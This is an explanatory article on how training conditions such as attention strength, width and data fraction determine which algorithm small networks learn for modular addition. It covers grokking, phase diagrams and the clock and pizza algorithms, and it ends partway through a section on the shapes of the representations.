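# How training conditions determine which algorithm a neural network learns

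## Learned algorithms, training conditions and phase diagrams

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets using examples. When training succeeds, the network turns inputs into correct outputs through a sequence of intermediate computations, and that sequence is the algorithm it has learned. Two networks can fit the same examples equally well and still have learned different algorithms. To explain why a network learns one algorithm rather than another, researchers study the training conditions, meaning anything an experimenter can vary, such as the architecture, the data, the scale of the initial weights, the optimizer, and the length of training. Much of the evidence comes from small networks trained on artificial tasks, where researchers can inspect the trained network's internals to check what it computes.

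### Training, and what it leaves open

Training starts from random weights. The network processes a batch of examples, and a loss function turns its errors into a single number, lower for better answers. The gradient of the loss is the direction of change in the weights that raises the loss fastest, so the optimizer moves the weights a small step in roughly the opposite direction, then repeats with the next batch, often many thousands of times. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps lowering the loss. The seed is a number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) mostly used a transformer (the architecture behind current language models) with about 400,000 weights, not counting its embeddings,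 the lists of numbers that represent the input symbols. The paper's usual settings were a learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 1, a limit of 100,000 steps and three seeds per condition.

Each training example imposes roughly one equation on the weights, so when a network has more weights than equations, the examples do not determine the weights uniquely. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (2018) shows that with n weights and d data points, where n > d, the weight settings that fit the data perfectly usually form a surface of n − d dimensions. For example, a network with 1,000 weights and a single output, trained on 100 examples, would have a 900-dimensional surface of perfect solutions. *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) states the conditions for this result. The loss must be squared error, the activation function (the nonlinear function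 each neuron applies) must be smooth, and an example with several output numbers counts as several data points. The data may also need an arbitrarily small change, and the surface may be empty. Many networks in this literature use the ReLU activation, which has a corner at zero, so the theorem does not cover them and the count is only a guide.

### Weights, algorithm and function

Some of this freedom is trivial. A hidden layer computes a sum over its neurons,

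$$\sum_j a_j\,\sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j),$$

and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. As *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) sets out, swapping neurons therefore changes the weights and leaves the function alone. So does multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts the redundancy: a layer of $d_1$ neurons has $d_1!$ orderings and $d_1$ free scaling factors. Ten neurons already allow 3,628,800 orderings.

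The absolute value function |x| shows how networks can differ in their weights, their algorithms or the functions they compute. ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, so a network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with one neuron for positive inputs and one for negative. Swapping the two neurons, or doubling the weight into one and halving the weight out of it, changes the weights but leaves the computation essentially the same. Another network, with a direct connection from input to output, can compute |x| as 2·ReLU(x) − x. For x = −3, the first network adds 0 and 3, while the second subtracts −3 from 0. The two networks compute the same function through different intermediate steps, so they use different algorithms. A third network that computes ReLU(x) alone has learned a different function, since it returns 0 for −3, but it fits a training set of positive numbers as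 perfectly as the other two.

The weights, the algorithm and the input-output function are thus three separate levels. Many weight settings can implement the same algorithm, several algorithms can compute the same function, and several functions can fit the same training set.

Training conditions can select at either of the upper two levels, and the evidence needed is different. Where two algorithms agree on every input, no record of right and wrong answers can separate them, and a researcher has to look inside the network. The standard case is the clock and pizza algorithms, two ways of adding numbers on a circle, which Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found in networks that all reached 100% accuracy. (The agreement concerns the final answers. The numerical scores behind those answers differ, which helps to tell the two apart.)

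Two algorithms that agree on the training data but differ on new inputs can be told apart by their outputs, but only if somebody tries the right inputs. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents training pipelines that can return many predictors with equally strong scores, even on held-out data from the training domain, but very different behavior in deployment. Its examples include computer vision, medical imaging, clinical risk prediction and genomics. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) builds on this and defines underspecification in terms of the number of ways to fit the data that give different predictions outside the training distribution. If two algorithms give the same outputs on every input, which one a network runs matters for explaining the network from its internals but not for using it.

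### Modular addition and grokking

The standard test task is modular addition, in which counting starts again at the modulus, as it does at 12 on a clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12). A modulus p gives p² ordered pairs of numbers, and the network has to return the sum of each pair modulo p. For p = 97, one of the moduli in use, there are 9,409 pairs. The experimenter trains it on some of the pairs and withholds the rest. The share used for training is called the data fraction.

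Power and colleagues gave each number to the network as an abstract symbol, with no digits and no order, so learning the task is like filling in the blanks of a Sudoku table. Multiplication of nonzero numbers modulo a prime p and addition modulo p − 1 are therefore the same task to the network, up to a renaming of the symbols. The task suits the study of learned algorithms because the table is finite, so researchers can run the network on every possible input and measure agreement instead of assuming it. The mathematics is also fully understood, which makes a learned algorithm easier to recognize.

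Grokking is generalization that arrives long after the network has fitted its training data. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022, and their best-known example is a network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. Accuracy on the training half came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the withheld half barely improved until about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near 1,000,000. To make the delay conspicuous, they used no weight decay in this run and ten times their usual limit on training steps. Delays were typical when the training set was close to the smallest size that allowed any generalization within the step limit. With more data, accuracy on the training and withheld examples tended to rise together. On x³ + xy² + y (mod 97), the networks memorized the training data but did not generalize, even when trained on 95% of the table.

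In terms of the three levels, the division network fits the training half about equally well at step 1,000 and step 1,000,000 but computes different functions at the two points. Grokking is thus a case of selection between algorithms that differ on new inputs, and it happens slowly enough for an experimenter to watch.

The delay also occurs outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tables. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that involves no neural network. Both results are evidence against any explanation that depends on the details of transformers or modular arithmetic.

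Other experiments study in-context learning, in which a network solves a task from examples in its input, with no change to its weights. The network is given x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂) and then a new x, and has to estimate f(x). It may do so as if only the training tasks could occur (the dMMSE predictor) or as if any task from a Gaussian distribution could occur (the ridge predictor).

### How to make a phase diagram

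A phase diagram of water shows the temperatures and pressures at which it is ice, liquid or vapor. In a phase diagram of training, the axes are training conditions and the regions are learned outcomes. To make one, a researcher picks two axes, trains networks at many points across the plane, and computes an order parameter for each trained network, which is a measured quantity whose value indicates the network's phase. The researcher then draws the boundaries between phases.

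Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, made several phase diagrams, most with learning rate and weight decay as axes. They classified each run by when its accuracy passed 90% on the training data and on the validation data.

A run that passed both marks within 100,000 steps counted as comprehension if it passed the second less than 1,000 steps after the first, and as grokking otherwise. A run that passed only the training mark in that time counted as memorization, and one that passed neither counted as confusion.

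In their small model, grokking occupied a band between comprehension and memorization. The boundaries between these phases depend on conventional cut-offs. A run that generalizes 900 steps after fitting its training data counts as comprehension, and one that takes 1,100 steps counts as grokking, even if the two runs don't differ in kind. The famous division run of Power and colleagues would count as memorization because it had barely begun to generalize by step 100,000.

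Accuracy thresholds also can't separate algorithms that give the same answers, so phase diagrams of those algorithms need an order parameter that depends on more than accuracy. Zhong and colleagues varied the width of the network and the strength of attention (the part of a transformer that mixes information between input positions). They kept only runs that reached 100% validation accuracy and whose embeddings formed circles. For each run, they computed one quantity from the gradients of the output scores and another from the pattern of the scores themselves. They then used logistic regression, a standard way to fit a dividing line between two classes of points, to find the boundary.

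An order parameter can also be measured directly from the embeddings. For ordinary addition, Liu and colleagues checked whether the embeddings satisfied $E_i + E_j = E_m + E_n$ in all cases where i + j = m + n. The share of cases that pass is 1 if the embeddings lie evenly spaced along a line, and almost surely 0 if they are random. In both their theory and their trained networks, this share changed near a data fraction of 0.4. Such a boundary is the simplest kind of selection law, a rule that predicts from the training conditions which algorithm a network will learn, or with what probability.

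### Phase transition or crossover

Papers on neural networks often call any steep change a phase transition. The physics term demands more. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, explain that a true phase transition exists only in the limit of an infinitely large system; in a finite system, measured quantities normally change smoothly. The reason is visible in the form that the probability of an order-parameter value m takes in such theories:

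$$p(m) \propto e^{-\Lambda s(m)}$$

Here s(m) is low for values of m that fit the data and the prior well, and Λ is a number that grows with the size of the system. Suppose s differs by 0.01 between two values of m. At Λ = 10, the value with the lower s is about 1.1 times as probable as the other, and at Λ = 1,000 it is about 22,000 times as probable. If a training condition slowly changes which value has the lower s, the system's shift from one value to the other is gradual when the system is small and abrupt when it is large.

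Such a flip is a first-order transition. In a second-order transition, the order parameter grows continuously from zero, starting at a definite point. A crossover may look just as steep on a plot, but it stays smooth however large the system becomes. Lavie and colleagues found all three in one task, copying the previous symbol in a sequence. With standard (softmax) attention, the solution favored by their theory jumped to copying at around 300 training examples. With a simplified linear attention, a second-order transition first led to equal attention on all positions, and copying then emerged through a crossover. They checked the theory against networks trained in the ordinary way. A detail of the architecture can therefore determine both how abrupt the change is and where it occurs.

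A steep curve at one size therefore proves little. The steepness may even come from the measurement. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that some abrupt gains in ability are partly an artifact of discontinuous metrics, a criticism that *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) discusses. Repeating the sweep at several sizes would show whether the change sharpens.

In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for modular addition, using the modulus p as the size. Their order parameter compares the five strongest directions of variation in the network's internal representation with the rest. They trained 50 seeds at each of ten data fractions for 13 primes from 53 to 251, then ran a finer sweep with primes up to 397. The change grew steeper with p. At a true transition, one statistic should have the same value for all sizes, and its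 values approximately coincided at a data fraction of 0.39 in the first sweep and 0.42 in the second. The peak in variation between seeds also kept rising with p, whereas in a crossover it would level off, and a standard model comparison strongly favored growth.

This is much better evidence than a single steep curve, but it has limits. Bi and colleagues tested one architecture at one width, over less than a tenfold range of p, and compared growth with only one simple formula for leveling off. They also could not determine the order of the transition. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023) gives theoretical reasons to expect a jump. If there is one, seeds near the boundary should split into two groups. One statistic at the largest primes suggested a jump, but the seeds did not split.

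Most phase diagrams of learned algorithms have not been tested this way. Zhong and colleagues used a single modulus, p = 59, and reported both a sharp change from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm and networks that may combine the two. These results are equally compatible with a transition blurred by small size and with a crossover.

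## Attention strength and width: the clock and pizza algorithms

Zhong and colleagues mapped two algorithms, the clock and the pizza, against attention strength and width. Both algorithms place the numbers on a circle. The clock then adds the angles of the two input points, while the pizza takes the point halfway between them.

### The clock adds angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, were the first to find the clock algorithm, which they called Fourier multiplication. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the addition table modulo 113 and then reverse-engineered it. The network had four attention heads, each of which forms a weighted average of the information at the input positions, followed by a layer of 512 ReLU neurons.

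The embedding places each number a at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k is the frequency. With k = 1 the numbers sit around the circle in their usual order, and with k = 14 each step from a to a + 1 moves 14 places around. From the points for a and b, the network computes the point at angle w(a + b). It then gives every candidate answer c a score, called a logit:

$$Q_{abc} = \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

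The network outputs the candidate with the highest logit. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b modulo p. On an ordinary clock face, p = 12 and w = 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The angles add to 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, the position of 2. The logit is 1 for the answer 2 and 0.87 for its neighbors 1 and 3.

The network holds coordinates, though, and has no direct access to the angles. To get the coordinates of the summed angle it needs the identities

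$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin wa\,\cos wb + \cos wa\,\sin wb$$

Every term multiplies something that depends on a by something that depends on b. A linear layer can only add such quantities. Attention can multiply them, because a head's output is an attention weight times a value vector and both depend on the inputs. Suppose a head puts weight A on the first number and 1 − A on the second. Its output is then

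$$\tfrac12\,(v_a + v_b) + (A - \tfrac12)(v_a - v_b)$$

where v is the value vector for each number. Nanda and colleagues found that A − ½ was close to a multiple of cos wa − cos wb, up to a shift in the angle. If one component of v is the sine, the last product contains −(cos wa sin wb + sin wa cos wb), which is −sin(w(a + b)).

Two of the four heads multiplied in this way, at frequencies 35 and 52, while the other two only strengthened the embeddings. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The ReLU layer presumably computed the products for the other three, so even in the original clock, attention did only part of the multiplying.

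A single frequency would in principle be enough, but the correct answer would win by only a tiny margin. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 gets a logit of 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer. At frequency 35 the same wrong answer gets −0.990, so adding the two cosines removes this near-tie, and each further frequency removes others.

The evidence for this circuit is good. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the logits. When Nanda and colleagues deleted all other frequencies from the logits, the loss fell by 70%, while deleting the five instead reduced performance to chance. Four more networks, trained from other seeds, used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies varied.

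### The pizza averages points

To study what happens when attention cannot multiply, Zhong and colleagues compared two reference models trained to add modulo 59, a standard one-layer transformer and one with constant attention. Constant attention gives both positions the same weight whatever the numbers are, so the ReLU layer receives little more than the sum of the two embeddings.

Half of that sum is the midpoint between the two points on the circle:

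$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The midpoint thus lies in the direction of half the wanted angle, or on the opposite side of the center if the first cosine is negative. For example, 1 + 1 and 8 + 6 both give 2 modulo 12, and their midpoints are at 30° and 210°, on the same line through the center. Every other pair whose sum is 2 modulo 12 also has its midpoint on this line, sometimes at the center itself. Each of the 12 answers therefore corresponds to a pair of opposite slices, making 24 slices in total, which give the algorithm its name.

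The remaining job is to double the midpoint's angle, which turns both 30° and 210° into 60°. Absolute values are suited to this because they ignore which side of the center a point is on. For any angle t,

$$|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$$

The two sides agree exactly at 0°, 45° and 90° and never differ by more than 0.17. With t = w(a + b)/2, subtracting the absolute value of the midpoint's vertical coordinate from that of its horizontal coordinate gives approximately |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b)). The same subtraction on axes turned by 45° gives the matching sine. A final linear step combines the two into the logit

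$$Q_{abc} = \left|\cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The only nonlinear operation is the absolute value, which two ReLU neurons can compute. No step multiplies a quantity from a by a quantity from b.

For 8 + 6, the midpoint is (−0.75, −0.43). The first subtraction gives 0.75 − 0.43 = 0.32, and the one on the turned axes gives 0.61. The resulting logits are 0.69 for 2, 0.61 for 3 and 0.58 for 1, so the correct answer, 2, still has the highest logit although the approximation is crude. With exact doubling, the logit for 2 would equal the extra factor, cos 30° = 0.87.

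Trained networks double the angle more accurately than this two-term version. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied constant-attention transformers for addition modulo 59 and explained what the individual ReLU neurons do. Each neuron measures how far the midpoint extends in one direction φ, sets negative values to zero, and adds to the logits a cosine wave whose phase is twice φ. With neurons at many directions, the sum approximates an integral that doubles the angle exactly:

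$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\varphi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

Each neuron corresponds to one rectangle under the curve. In the main network, the sum over neurons differed from the integral by 3 to 5%, depending on the frequency. Of the 151 networks trained, 100 had the same main frequency on the input and output sides of every neuron, as the explanation requires. In those 100 networks, the error was below 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

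### Opposite numbers and accompanying pizzas

The factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| is the main weakness of the pizza algorithm. On the clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the center of the circle, the factor is cos 90° = 0, and all twelve logits are 0. The pair 2 and 8 has the same midpoint but sums to 10 instead of 8, so no later layer could recover the answers from the midpoint alone.

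With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, but nearly opposite pairs have factors close to 0. Using several frequencies helps here too, because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not nearly opposite on another. The constant-attention reference model had three main circles, with frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For two numbers 26 apart, the factors on these circles are 0.03, 0.53 and 0.34, respectively.

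Zhong and colleagues tested the role of the circles by deleting parts of the embedding. With only one circle left, the pizza model was right on 32.8% of pairs, and its accuracy dropped to zero at particular values of a − b, as the pizza formula predicts. With the three main circles, it was right on 91.4%. The standard-attention model kept 100% accuracy with three circles, and its errors with a single circle did not depend on a − b. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits of the isolated pizza circles, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

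The model had a second remedy, which Zhong and colleagues call accompanying pizzas. Each main circle came with a companion circle on which all the angles are doubled. On the clock face, 1 and 7 move from 30° and 210° to 60° and 420°, which is the same point, so the worst pair for the main circle becomes the best pair for its companion. The companion adds to the logit a term

$$-\cos(w(a-b))\,\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

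whose first factor is +1 for opposite numbers. For equal numbers it is −1, which counts against the right answer, so the companion has to have less weight than the main circle. The table shows what happens modulo 12 if the companion has half the main circle's weight.

| Distance from a to b | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza factor | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
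| Companion factor | −1.00 | −0.87 | −0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Pizza plus half the companion | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The combined factor stays between 0.50 and 0.75, so it is not close to zero for any input pair. It also varies much less than the pizza factor, which brings the logits closer to those of a clock, where the factor is constant.

Yip and colleagues found this flattening in their main network. The clock formula fitted the network's logits better than the pizza formula (R² of 0.98 against 0.86), even though constant attention rules out multiplication in the heads. They traced the difference to a second, weaker frequency in the neurons. This frequency is usually twice the main one and contributes the same term as an accompanying pizza.

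In the reference model of Zhong and colleagues, by contrast, removing the companions at the end of training lowered accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. They conjecture that companions form early to cover the gaps and that weight decay then prunes them. Zhong and colleagues used a weight decay of 2 and Yip and colleagues used 0.01, which fits this conjecture, but other settings also differed.

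### Two measures for sorting networks

Zhong and colleagues sorted their networks with two order parameters. Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in the two embeddings:

$$s_g = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(a,b,c)\in S} \mathrm{sim}\!\left(\frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_a},\ \frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_b}\right)$$

Here sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients that point the same way and 0 for gradients at right angles, and S is a random set of 100 triples. If a network uses only the sum of the embeddings, a change to either one has the same effect, so the pizza should score close to 1. In the clock, the response to a change in a depends on b and vice versa. For the clock formula above, the similarity is cos(w(a − b)), which averages 0 over all pairs. The constant-attention model scored 99.37%. The standard-attention model scored 33.36%, which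 is well above what a pure clock would give.

Distance irrelevance is based on the logits of the correct answers, $L_{i,j}$ for inputs i and j. It measures how much they vary among pairs with the same difference d, relative to how much they vary overall:

$$q = \frac{\frac{1}{p}\sum_{d}\mathrm{std}_i\,(L_{i,i+d})}{\mathrm{std}_{i,j}\,(L_{i,j})}$$

In a perfect pizza the correct logit depends only on the difference, so the numerator is 0. In a clock the difference should be irrelevant, so q should be close to 1. The constant-attention model scored 0.17 and the standard-attention model 0.85. Zhong and colleagues describe 0 to 0.4 as typical of pizzas and 0.4 to 1 of clocks. When the measures conflict, they treat low distance irrelevance as the better evidence for a pizza and use high gradient symmetricity to rule out a clock.

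### The sweep over attention rate and width

The reference models differ only in their attention, and the attention rate α interpolates between them. In every head, Zhong and colleagues replaced the attention matrix M by

$$M' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha)J$$

where J is a matrix of ones. A rate of 1 is standard attention and a rate of 0 is constant attention. They trained one set of one-layer transformers at width 128 with attention rates drawn evenly from 0 to 1, and another set that also varied the width from 32 to 512. A third set had two to four layers. Each network trained on 80% of the table for 20,000 passes, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 2.

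At width 128, networks with low attention rates learned the pizza algorithm and those with high rates learned the clock algorithm, with a clear change in between. When width also varied, the boundary between the two algorithms was nearly a straight line, with wider networks needing a higher attention rate to learn the clock.

Zhong and colleagues attribute both findings to the balance between attention and the linear layers. Strong attention lets the network multiply, which favors the clock. As the network gets wider, the linear layers handle longer vectors and become more capable, but each attention weight is still a single number, so greater width favors the pizza. The sweep is consistent with this explanation but doesn't isolate it, because width sets the size of the embedding, the heads and the ReLU layer all at once, while the number of heads stays at four. If attention is limited by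 how many weights it has, adding heads at a fixed width should shift the boundary in the clock's favor.

Extending the line beyond the sampled range led to one successful prediction, that a wide enough network should learn the pizza algorithm even with standard attention. Zhong and colleagues trained networks of width 1,024 at an attention rate of 1 and, after several tries, found one with a gradient symmetricity of 0.995 and a distance irrelevance of 0.156. This proves that such pizzas exist, but a single case found this way is little evidence of how common they are. Pizzas, clocks and a change between them also appeared with a smoother activation function, with separate embeddings for the two inputs, and with an equals sign added to the input.

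At an attention rate of 0, the architecture largely determines which algorithm the network learns. Zhong and colleagues prove that any symmetric linear combination of the sines and cosines of two angles contains the factor cos((x − y)/2). So if the embeddings are circular and the ReLU layer receives only their sum, the layer's input automatically contains the pizza algorithm's distance factor, and the gradients are almost symmetric by construction. Results at higher attention rates are more informative, because there the network could multiply but sometimes doesn't.

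Attention also affects how fast a network generalizes. In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, Yildirim (2026) fixed the attention weights to be equal in transformers that add modulo 113, and the grokking delay disappeared. Speed could matter for the map because the clock takes time to form. Zhong and colleagues saw a pizza-like pattern gradually dissolve early in the training of one standard-attention network. The boundary they drew between the clock and the pizza after 20,000 passes may therefore lie elsewhere after shorter or longer training.

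### Thresholds, hybrids and networks without circles

Zhong and colleagues fitted the boundary by logistic regression after classifying runs as pizzas if their gradient symmetricity was above 98% and their distance irrelevance was below 0.6. Different cut-offs would move the boundary. The 0.6 cut-off is looser than the 0.4 they give as the usual upper end for pizzas, so a network with a distance irrelevance of 0.5 falls on the pizza side of that cut-off, even though that value is in the typical range for clocks.

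Some networks are probably neither purely clock nor purely pizza. Each circle in the embedding can work independently, so one network can run the clock on some circles and the pizza on others. Zhong and colleagues suggest that such hybrids explain why their measures take intermediate values near the boundary between the two algorithms. A single number for the whole network cannot distinguish a hybrid from a network in which every circle uses something between the clock and the pizza.

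High distance irrelevance is weak evidence that attention is multiplying, because a network without attention can also have it. Zhong and colleagues trained such a network, in which the two embeddings enter the ReLU layer side by side instead of as a sum. Its distance irrelevance was very high, as for a clock, and its logit patterns resembled a clock's without matching them. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) recomputed both measures on all possible triples for networks trained with somewhat different settings. Neither measure always separated constant from standard attention, though gradient symmetricity did better. That paper and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) both argue that clock and pizza networks run one common algorithm.

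The map includes only networks with circular embeddings, which is its largest gap. To count as circular, a network had to score at least 99.5% on a test of how closely the four strongest directions in its embedding follow single cosine waves. Only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers passed, along with 9.95% of those with two layers, 11.55% with three and 6.08% with four. The test is strict, so some of the excluded networks may be ordinary clocks or pizzas with a little noise, and Zhong and colleagues found pizza-like scores among them. Others look quite different. In some, the strongest direction arranges the numbers along a line. In others, the numbers trace three-dimensional curves that resemble Lissajous figures, the patterns made by plotting waves of different frequencies against each other. Zhong and colleagues left these networks for later work. McCracken and colleagues attribute the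 curves to plots that combine directions belonging to different frequencies. If so, the curves need not indicate a new algorithm.

The plots of attention rate and width become noisier when the non-circular networks are included. For one-layer networks, the boundary therefore predicts the algorithm only if the embedding turns out circular, which happens in about a third of runs. For deeper networks, it happens in about a tenth of runs.

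## Whether clock and pizza are two algorithms or one

In 2025, two papers from overlapping teams challenged this map. McCracken and colleagues argue that clocks and pizzas follow one strategy, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that networks with standard attention, the supposed clocks, send nearly the same input to the ReLU layer as pizzas do. The challenge is stronger on whether attention really multiplies its inputs, which is a question of fact, than on whether the two procedures count as one strategy, which is partly a matter of definition.

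### Approximate cosets

The Chinese Remainder Theorem splits a calculation with a large modulus into calculations with smaller ones. A clock face has 12 hours, and 12 = 3 × 4. Because 3 and 4 share no factor greater than 1, the remainders after division by 3 and by 4 determine the hour. For 8 + 6 = 14, both remainders are 2. The hours with remainder 2 after division by 3 are 2, 5, 8 and 11, and those with remainder 2 after division by 4 are 2, 6 and 10. Only 2 is in both sets, so 8 + 6 is 2 on the clock. Mathematicians call such evenly spaced sets cosets.

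A cosine can pick out a coset. With modulus 12 and frequency 4, cos(2π·4a/12) equals 1 for a = 0, 3, 6 and 9 and −0.5 for every other number, so a ReLU neuron that receives this value is active only on that coset. A prime modulus such as 59 or 113 has no useful cosets, because it has no factors to divide by. The cosine still comes close. With modulus 13 and the same frequency, it takes these values:

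| Number a | 0 | 3, 10 | 6, 7 | 4, 9 | 1, 12 | 2, 11 | 5, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.12 | −0.35 | −0.75 | −0.97 |

The neuron is now active on the seven numbers within three steps of 0, where each step adds or subtracts 3 modulo 13. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. The activation falls gradually as the number of steps from 0 increases, whereas all members of an exact coset would produce the same activation.

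Their model of a single neuron, the simple neuron, has a frequency and two preferred inputs, s and t. It receives

$$\cos(w(a-s)) + \cos(w(b-t))$$

and adds to the logit of each answer c an amount proportional to cos(w(c − s − t)). It is therefore most active when a is a few steps from s and b a few steps from t, and it then supports answers a few steps from s + t. All the neurons of one frequency together favor an approximate coset around the correct answer. Adding up several frequencies does the job of intersecting the cosets, since only the correct answer is at the peak of every cosine.

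McCracken and colleagues tested the model by replacing neurons with fitted sine waves. Accuracy stayed at 100% over much of a wide grid of learning rates and weight decays, with ten seeds at each point. The simple form fitted well in the first layer, even with standard attention. Many neurons in later layers of transformers also needed a term in a + b, which is the kind of product the clock requires.

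However, the strategy is so general that it is little help in deciding whether clocks and pizzas differ. The paper acknowledges that its proof about simple neurons responding to approximate cosets works for any sinusoidal neuron, so any network built from such neurons counts as using the strategy. McCracken and colleagues accept this generality and compare clock and pizza to two programs for breadth-first search (exploring a network of points level by level), one storing its data in a queue and the other in a linked list.

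The link to the exact theorem is also loose. At modulus 66, networks learned frequencies that correspond to exact cosets more often than other frequencies, which the paper presents as strong evidence for its account. At modulus 91 (7 × 13), all frequencies were about equally common over 100,000 seeds, just as at the prime modulus 89. The paper presents this as strong evidence too, arguing that networks learn the same thing for prime and composite moduli. Because the account fits both results, it does not predict which frequencies a network will learn.

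### How many frequencies a network needs

The account does predict that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Suppose the modulus is 59, and a wrong answer counts as a rival at a frequency if its cosine there is at least 0.5. About a third of the 58 wrong answers are rivals at any one frequency. If the frequencies are random, each additional one divides the number of wrong answers that are rivals at every frequency so far by about three, which is why the growth is logarithmic. On average, 0.7 such rivals are left after four frequencies and 0.2 after five.

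McCracken and colleagues turn this idea into a formula. With m random frequencies of equal weight, the correct logit exceeds every other logit by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

$$m > \frac{2\ln p - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

For ρ = ½ and δ ≈ 0.156, this reduces to m > ln p, where ln p is 4.1 for p = 59 and 4.7 for p = 113. The derivation is partly heuristic because it replaces the cosine with a parabola that is accurate only near the peak and assumes that the frequencies are independent. In networks trained modulo 91, however, frequencies 1 and 4 were less common when frequency 2 was present.

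The counts in trained networks closely followed a logarithmic curve, for moduli from 3 to 4,999 in networks without attention and up to 4,013 in transformers. But other training conditions changed with the modulus. In the networks without attention, the number of neurons was eight times the modulus, and the weight decay fell from 0.005 at the smallest modulus to 0.0000005 at the largest. The growth is compatible with the formula, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of the modulus.

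The number of frequencies a network learns depends strongly on its architecture. A one-hot network has no trainable embedding and receives each number as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the number's position. With one hidden layer, such a network learns about p/2 frequencies, which is all the distinct ones, because k and p − k give the same cosine. For p = 59 that is 29 frequencies, and it is the solution with the largest possible margin between right and wrong answers. McCracken and colleagues found that adding either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the count to a handful, but they say they do not know why.

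Work from 2026 confirms the result for one-hot networks with one hidden layer. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues trained such a network, with 512 ReLU neurons, on the whole addition table modulo 23. Each neuron had a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 frequencies. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) also reports neurons spread evenly over all the frequencies in a network trained on every pair.

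Depth may reduce the number of frequencies less than a logarithm suggests. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained one-hot networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 31, where 15 frequencies are available and ln p is 3.4. Their standard networks needed 6.7 frequencies on average to keep 95% of their accuracy, while networks trained with a feedback controller instead of ordinary backpropagation needed 9.3. The number of frequencies needed for a given accuracy is not quite the number learned, but these figures suggest that the number learned depends on the training method as well as the depth.

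### Discs, tori and circles

Clocks and pizzas both use only a few frequencies, but they should differ in the information that attention passes to the ReLU layer. In a clock, attention has already done the multiplication, so the ReLU layer should receive the point at angle w(a + b). All pairs with the same sum then land on the same point, and the points for all pairs form a circle.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that simple neurons produce other shapes. The shape depends on the preferred inputs s and t, which correspond to the phases of the two waves. If the phases match, so that s = t in every neuron of one frequency, the input to each neuron is

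$$\cos ws\,(\cos wa + \cos wb) + \sin ws\,(\sin wa + \sin wb)$$

Every neuron receives a mixture of the same two quantities, the coordinates of the sum of the two embedded points. These sums fill a disc, and each is twice the corresponding midpoint in the pizza algorithm.

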